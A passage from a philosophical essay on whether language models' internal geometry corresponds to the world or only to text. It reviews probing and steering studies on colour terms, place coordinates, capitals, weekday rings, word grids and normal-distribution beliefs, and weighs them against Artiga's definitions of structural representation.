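Søgaard's reply shows that text may contain enough information to determine which words go with which things. But finding the pairing requires both structures, and the octopus has only one. Even if only one pairing fits, the octopus's success could still depend only on the match with the signals. Williams therefore thinks that structural accounts face their own version of the worry, because a system that only exchanges text seems to perform only textual tasks.

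### Colours and places reconsidered

Two well-known studies looked for resemblance to the world before this problem received much attention. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared three language models' representations of 18 common colour terms with the terms' positions in CIELAB, a space in which distance approximates perceived difference. It placed each term at the average position of the colour samples that people had given that name.

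They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the two tables of similarities. BERT, one of the three models, scored 0.24 in its best layer when the colour words appeared in simple fixed sentences, and 0.19 on average across layers. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.24 means that the model and human perception agree on which of two pairs of colours is more alike about 62% of the time.

Abdou and colleagues also tested simpler methods. Fixed word vectors from the program fastText scored 0.23, and a table of which words occur within three words of each colour term scored 0.17. Another model, RoBERTa, reached 0.33 in its best layer when given colour words alone, but scores in that condition averaged close to zero across layers. The researchers concluded that pretrained models capture colour structure markedly better than simple statistics. For BERT, the advantage over fastText looks small, and the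 comparison seems more interesting for showing how much of the resemblance was already in the word counts.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found evidence that language models learn a model of the world rather than just superficial statistics. They gave the Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, among other inputs. Linear probes on the largest model predicted the places' coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.91 and the figures' years of death with an $R^2$ of 0.84.

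Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a probe could seem to find a map in a model that had none. If the model merely had a separate direction for each country, the probe could multiply each direction by that country's latitude and add the results, which would put every place at the centre of its country. They therefore refitted the probes with one country left out at a time. Their error measure was the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where chance is 0.5. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right position, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence for a map. They also found a single unit in the smallest model that changed the predicted decade of a song, film or book when they fixed its value.

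Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probing on fixed word vectors. The simplest method averaged the vectors for the words in a name. Another used one fixed vector per Wikipedia article, which removes any doubt about which place or person a name refers to. These are the results for names that have such an article vector:

| Vectors | $R^2$, latitude and longitude | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death |
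|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Fixed article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Ordinary words carry much of this information. The vectors for names of places further east are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for places further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Knowing only which country a place is in would give an $R^2$ of about 0.96, so a score of 0.9 does not require any information about where places are within a country. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes correlated at only 0.35.

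That last figure probably understates what the model contains. Most of a probe's error depends on getting the country right, so fitting the probe puts little weight on finer differences. When Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that country membership could predict and fitted a new probe, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55. Also removing what the fixed word vectors could predict lowered it only to 0.46. Llama-2 therefore seems to encode some within-country geography that averaged word vectors lack.

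Prediction was much harder when whole continents were left out. For every kind of vector, predictions for the missing continent were worse than guessing the average coordinates. This is evidence against a map that a linear probe could extend to new regions, but perhaps not against every kind of map. On Karkada and colleagues' theory, the probe adds up waves whose sum approximates a straight line over the places it was fitted on, but the sum may not stay straight beyond those places.

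Probes of fixed word vectors are nearly as accurate as probes of a language model. Fixed word vectors also match the world, so this result does not show that the language model represents only text. We should expect accurate probes whether the model represents the world or only text, and Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack a model of the world.

### What counts as success for a language model

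If structural resemblance alone doesn't determine whether a model represents text or the world, defenders of the structural account have to ask which resemblance explains the model's success, and that depends on the model's task. In the example where Poland moves its capital to Kraków, "Warsaw" is still correct as a prediction of what people write, but false as an answer about Poland.

Williams chooses between these standards by looking at how training stabilised the model's habits. In pretraining, the learning procedure compares the model's prediction with the next word in the training text. True continuations may be common, but the update does not depend on whether they are true. In later training on human feedback, people compare answers, often for honesty and helpfulness, and a second network learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. False answers tend to lose these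 comparisons because they are false, so truth helps to explain why the model answers as it does.

One could object that raters reward what they believe, so they will prefer "Warsaw" if they have not heard about Kraków either. Williams's treatment of frogs suggests a reply. Just as the frogs' snapping persisted because it caught flies, raters' approval could have shaped the model because it usually went to true answers. This reply is weaker where raters cannot check the facts, since they may then approve what sounds plausible.

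Knowing a model's task is not enough to determine whether the model uses a correspondence with text or with the world. A model trained only to predict text might use a correspondence with the world as an intermediate step. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capitals and then adjust its answer towards common mistakes. Or it could rely only on which country and city names tend to occur together.

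Williams proposes testing whether the resemblance is to the world or to text by changing the arrangement of activation vectors to match one or the other more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. This requires cases where the two differ, such as capitals that are not the city most often mentioned with their country. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, "Abuja". For a model with only pretraining, better performance means predicting text more accurately, while for one trained on feedback it can mean giving true answers more often.

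An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), which Williams discusses, comes close. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then pushed the activations for city names towards or away from the positions that the probes associated with the true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Both models had only been pretrained, so on Williams's account Chen and colleagues should have scored the answers by how probable they were in text, not by whether they were true. They also changed only how well the activations matched the map, with no comparable change to how well they matched word statistics, so the result cannot show which of the two the models relied on.

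## Experiments on whether networks use the geometry

When Chen and colleagues pushed the vectors for city names away from their true coordinates, the models got worse at naming the country. The models therefore depend on where a city's vector lies. But a structural correspondence is a match between relations, so we also need to know whether the models depend on where the cities' vectors lie relative to one another.

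### What an intervention has to change

Under the loosest of Artiga's definitions, the match only has to explain how the system uses its individual states. The next definition requires the system to use relations between states, and a stricter one requires some component that responds to those relations. To show that a network meets more than the loosest definition, an experiment has to weaken the match between relations while leaving each state's own links in place, and find that performance drops.

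Steering experiments rarely show that a network uses the relations between its representations. Steering replaces one activation vector and changes the output, but the same would happen in a network with a separate rule for each weekday. Engels and colleagues' moves around Mistral's weekday circle and the Manifold Probe's edits to release dates therefore show only sensitivity to position. If a network is sensitive to relations, moving one vector should change how it processes another. In the toy network that rotates by a seventh of a circle, for example, moving the Tuesday point makes the answer for Monday wrong.

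Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evidence often identifies only an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that we can't tell apart using the available interactions with a model. A successful intervention shows that a change in one place alters the output under the tested conditions, but several mechanisms may respond in the same way. The two toy networks belong to the same class if we can only move a network between its existing weekday points.

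Geometry can also be readable from a network's activations without being necessary for its task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes small transformers whose activations encode how deeply brackets are nested and how far apart they are. Transformers move information between tokens through attention, and cutting one attention link made accuracy collapse, whereas removing the directions for depth or distance did not. Other interventions suggested that attention made some use of the removed directions, so the network probably used the geometry without depending on it.

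### One vector for many capitals

An earlier experiment comes closer to testing a relation. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) gave models a worked example, such as France and Paris, and then asked for the capital of Poland. At a certain layer, the model adds a vector to its running total, which changes its leading answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

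They took this vector from the Polish prompt and added it in unrelated prompts, where it could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". They did the same for two other tasks in GPT2-Medium:

| Task | Target became the top answer | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | 37% |
| Lowercase to uppercase | 53.5% | 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

The target often rose in the model's ranking without reaching the top. The method worked only for relations that pair each item with exactly one other.

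The same vector works for many countries, so it cannot contain the name of a capital. Suppose that the rest of the network just takes the inner product of the result with a direction for each word. The added vector then changes the score for "Beijing" by the same amount in every prompt. In this invented example, it subtracts 5 from every country and adds 3 to every capital:

| Vector | "China" | "Beijing" | "Poland" | "Warsaw" |
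|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| China, after the addition | 5 | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| Poland | 2 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Poland, after the addition | −3 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

"Beijing" ranks above "Warsaw" in the second row because the China vector already overlapped more with the direction for "Beijing" than with the direction for "Warsaw". On this simple picture, the method depends on a relation, namely that each country's vector lies closer to its own capital's direction than to those of other capitals.

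Williams treats the result as a hint of causal sensitivity to relations. He also suggests, somewhat speculatively by his own account, that the model might compute the offset from "France" to "Paris" and then apply it to "Poland". If so, some component would take a relation between two vectors as its input, as Artiga's stricter definition requires. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* suggests that the added vectors may be the ones we get by subtracting "Greece" from "Athens".

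But the model could also have learned a fixed vector that means "give the capital", and the example in the prompt could switch it on. Later layers might then look up each capital separately. The experiment therefore satisfies the loosest definition and gives some support for the second. To establish the second definition, researchers would have to change the offset between one country and its capital, keep everything else about the two vectors the same, and show that the model then fails for that country.

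### Curves through activations and outputs

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026), Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues tested whole curves instead of single offsets. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition questions about days, months, letters and people's ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

They recorded the activation vector at the last token in layer 28 and averaged it over all prompts with the same correct answer. The Wednesday point is the average for questions whose answer is Wednesday, whereas Engels and colleagues moved points for the day mentioned in the question. They reduced the averages to 64 principal components and drew a smooth curve that passes through every average. The curve is closed for days and months and open for letters and ages.

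They then did the same for the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They measured the distance between two such lists, $p$ and $q$, with the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt p-\sqrt q\big\|$$

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. The weekday outputs also form a ring, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to its neighbours.

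If the two curves have the same shape up to scale, distances along one should be proportional to distances along the other. These are the correlations with distances along the output curve:

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

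The two highest correlations, for letters and ages, are weak evidence because the researchers themselves put the points in alphabetical or numerical order. The distance from age 20 to age 50 is then the sum of thirty steps along each curve, so distances on both curves grow with the number of steps. If step lengths varied randomly by 20%, independently on the two curves, the correlation over all pairs of the 91 ages would still be about 0.997. Curves through 91 unrelated words, placed in the same arbitrary order, could have an equally high correlation.

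The weekday and month results are more informative, because Wurgaft and colleagues ordered those points by their measured angle in the two leading principal components. The second column also compares unlike quantities, straight lines in one space and paths along a curve in the other, so any strongly bent curve would do badly.

### Following the curve or cutting across it

The correlations involve no intervention, so Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model from one answer to another, for example from Tuesday to Friday. They took 50 steps either along the activation curve or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, the probability moved from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single answer.

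The experiment measured how unnatural a path was by summing the distances, $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, from each output $p$ to the nearest point $q$ on the output curve. A lower total means the outputs stayed closer to what the model produces without steering.

They also ran the procedure in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve, then searched for activation vectors that would produce the outputs along it, starting from a straight line. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that the search had recovered the activation curve exactly.

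| Task | Total distance, along the curve | Total distance, straight line | Reverse search, $R^2$ | Straight line, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

These results show that the vector's position matters and that the region around the curve differs from other regions. But the curve passes exactly through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, so we would expect a path along it from Tuesday to Friday to produce those answers in that order, even if the network had a separate rule for each point. If we drew a curve through the vectors for seven fruits in alphabetical order and steered along it, the model would presumably name the fruits in alphabetical order too.

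The comparison with straight lines has another weakness. When steering along the curve, the researchers changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. When steering along the straight line, they replaced the whole vector, which could explain some of the strange outputs.

The reverse search is better evidence because its only target was the outputs. It could vary just the first 32 of the 64 components, and its results were still much closer to the curve than a straight line is. But an $R^2$ of 0.47 to 0.78 leaves considerable room for other vectors with similar effects. For three of the tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues also had to add a small penalty to stop the search drifting towards unusually long vectors.

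By Artiga's test, these experiments reach only the loosest definition, like the light-sensitive cell whose firing rates follow the order of light intensities.

### A match with the model's own answers

The two curves also compare the model's activations with its own outputs. If Llama consistently placed Wednesday straight after Monday, its activations and outputs could share that mistaken order, and the correlation between them would be just as high. Matching the outputs means matching the calendar only because the model usually answers correctly.

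The choice of layer makes this more of a problem. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the researchers chose a late one on purpose so that the model would have finished computing the geometry. By then it has probably worked out most of the answer. To see how outputs could impose a shape on activations, consider the very last vector, $h$, after its final rescaling. The model gives each word $i$ a direction $u_i$, and the probabilities of any two words satisfy

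$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(u_i-u_j)\cdot h$$

The probabilities of the seven days therefore fix the position of $h$ in up to six dimensions. If the model splits probability between neighbouring days, the arrangement of these vectors has to reflect that, whether or not a ring helped it find the answer. Four layers earlier, $h$ is less closely tied to the probabilities, but much of the arrangement may still come from the output.

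One of the additional experiments, on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, fits this explanation. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the weekday questions by the number of days to add, up to 20, and the groups formed a stack of rings. Steering around a ring for a larger number of days produced the weekdays in the same order but with more uncertainty. The geometry therefore encodes both the answer and the model's uncertainty about it.

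In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) left fewer choices to the researcher. They trained an encoder to place activation vectors from the same layer so that the distances between them matched differences between outputs, without telling it the order of the days or labelling individual prompts. Steering with this learned geometry reached the target answer in all four tasks. Its paths were closer to natural outputs than the earlier methods' paths for weekdays and months, but further from them for letters and ages.

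At least for the small sets, this answers the objection that the order had to be put in by hand. It does not address the objection about the late layer, because Oozeer and colleagues took their distances from the outputs. They also decline to claim that a truly smooth curve exists, because their data cover a few hundred facts in about 21 wordings each.

### A grid of words and a car on a hill

Two further tasks from Wurgaft and colleagues bear on these objections. In one, they assigned ordinary nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words, each next to the previous one on the grid. They also used a 9 × 9 cylinder, on which the model gave over 80% of its probability to permitted next words.

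Distances along a surface fitted to the activations correlated at 0.99 with distances along a surface fitted to the outputs, for both the grid and the cylinder. This correlation is high partly because the researchers fitted both surfaces to the known grid coordinates. Straight-line distances between activations don't use those coordinates, and they still correlated with distances along the output surface at 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. Steering could also move the model's apparent position up or down the grid with little effect on its horizontal position.

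The grid addresses part of the first objection, because it is a structure outside the model that the researchers invented, so the model could not have learned it in training. It also makes it less likely that the activations simply inherit their geometry from the outputs. Adjacent points on a grid never share a neighbour, so if "film" and "rain" were adjacent, perfect predictions at those words would not overlap. Points two steps apart share at least one neighbour, so their predictions would overlap. Activations that merely copied perfect outputs would therefore put adjacent words further apart than words two steps apart, unlike a grid. This argument is only suggestive, because Llama's predictions are imperfect.

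The other task used a network trained to predict video frames of a car trying to climb out of a valley. The researchers fitted a curve to the activations of the network's encoder, which processes each incoming frame, so that points along the curve corresponded to the car's positions. Distances along this curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along an output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight lines.

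The researchers computed the "output" probabilities from the distances between activation vectors, so the 0.99 is not independent evidence. The frames the network generates are independent evidence. Along the curve, they show the car moving smoothly up the hill, while along the straight line the car becomes blurred or ambiguous and then jumps.

These frames are probably the best reply to the objection about late layers, since the encoder's vector still has to pass through a recurrent network and a decoder. They also connect the activations to a position in a simulated world. But the curve nearly closes on itself, because the network gives similar vectors to the wall on the left and the goal on the right. Straight-line distance between the encoder's vectors seems to depend more on what the frames look like than on where the car is. As with the weekdays, moving the vector from one place to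 another shows only that each place has its own effect.

### Beliefs about a normal distribution

In an earlier study, *The Shape of Beliefs* (February 2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers could therefore read the model's "belief" about the mean and spread from its output and compare it with the true values.

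As the mean varied from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activation vectors formed a smooth curve. They formed another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200. Linear probes identified which of the nine means was used with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last, compared with 0.11 for guessing. A probe that separated 300 from 350 also worked for nearby pairs of means but did worse on pairs farther away, so no single direction tracked the mean over the whole range.

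Sarfati and colleagues also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean followed quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The activation vectors moved from one region of the map to the other, so the arrangement tracks the evidence in the prompt.

The steering experiment started with vectors for a mean of 300, and the target was 500. Moving the vectors in a straight line towards the average vector for 700 made the standard deviation of the outputs far too large by the time their mean reached 500. Moving them along the curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

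The failure of the straight line is less obvious than it sounds. The researchers intervened in the last layer, after which the model only rescales the vector and takes inner products. Without the rescaling, a point halfway along the line averages the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities, up to a constant. For two exact normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$, this gives

$$\frac12\left[-\frac{(x-300)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{(x-700)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]=-\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

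which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original spread. The straight line should then have worked perfectly. One possible reason it did not is that the model gives very unlikely numbers more probability than a normal distribution does, which would widen the average.

The study improves on the weekday experiments because its target is the distribution behind the numbers, not just the model's own answers. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the geometry, since almost no processing remains after the last layer. It also meets only Artiga's loosest definition, because each position on the curve could have its effect independently of the others.

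### Where a network could compare vectors

Better evidence of use would come from layers that are still computing the answer. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) examines such layers using texts about several entities and their attributes. The middle layers encode which entity and which relation is in question along a few directions, like the row and column of a table. Changing the activations along two of these directions made the model give the attribute from the cell at the new position. This shows that later layers use the position to find the answer, though they could still have a separate response for each cell.

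*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) isolates the part of an activation vector that depends jointly on several tokens and tests its causal role. Answering "four days after Monday", for example, requires combining "four" and "Monday". But once the model has formed a vector that depends on both words, that vector is a single position in activation space, so the result of intervening on it would be ambiguous in the same way.

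Attention is a more promising place to look, because it takes inner products between vectors from different tokens. The clearest example so far is how Claude 3.5 Haiku compares character count with line width. If Gurnee and colleagues are right, one component responds to a relation between two vectors, and the model breaks lines correctly because that relation matches how much room is left. That would satisfy both Artiga's second definition and the stricter one that requires a component sensitive to relations.

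The grid of nouns would allow a direct test. Suppose "film" and "rain" are neighbours on the grid. Researchers could shift the vectors for "rain" throughout the prompt, check that the model still recognises the word, and then measure its predictions after other words. If the model finds the next word by comparing positions, "rain" should become less likely after "film" and more likely after the words near its new position. If the model has memorised which words follow which, these predictions should stay the same.
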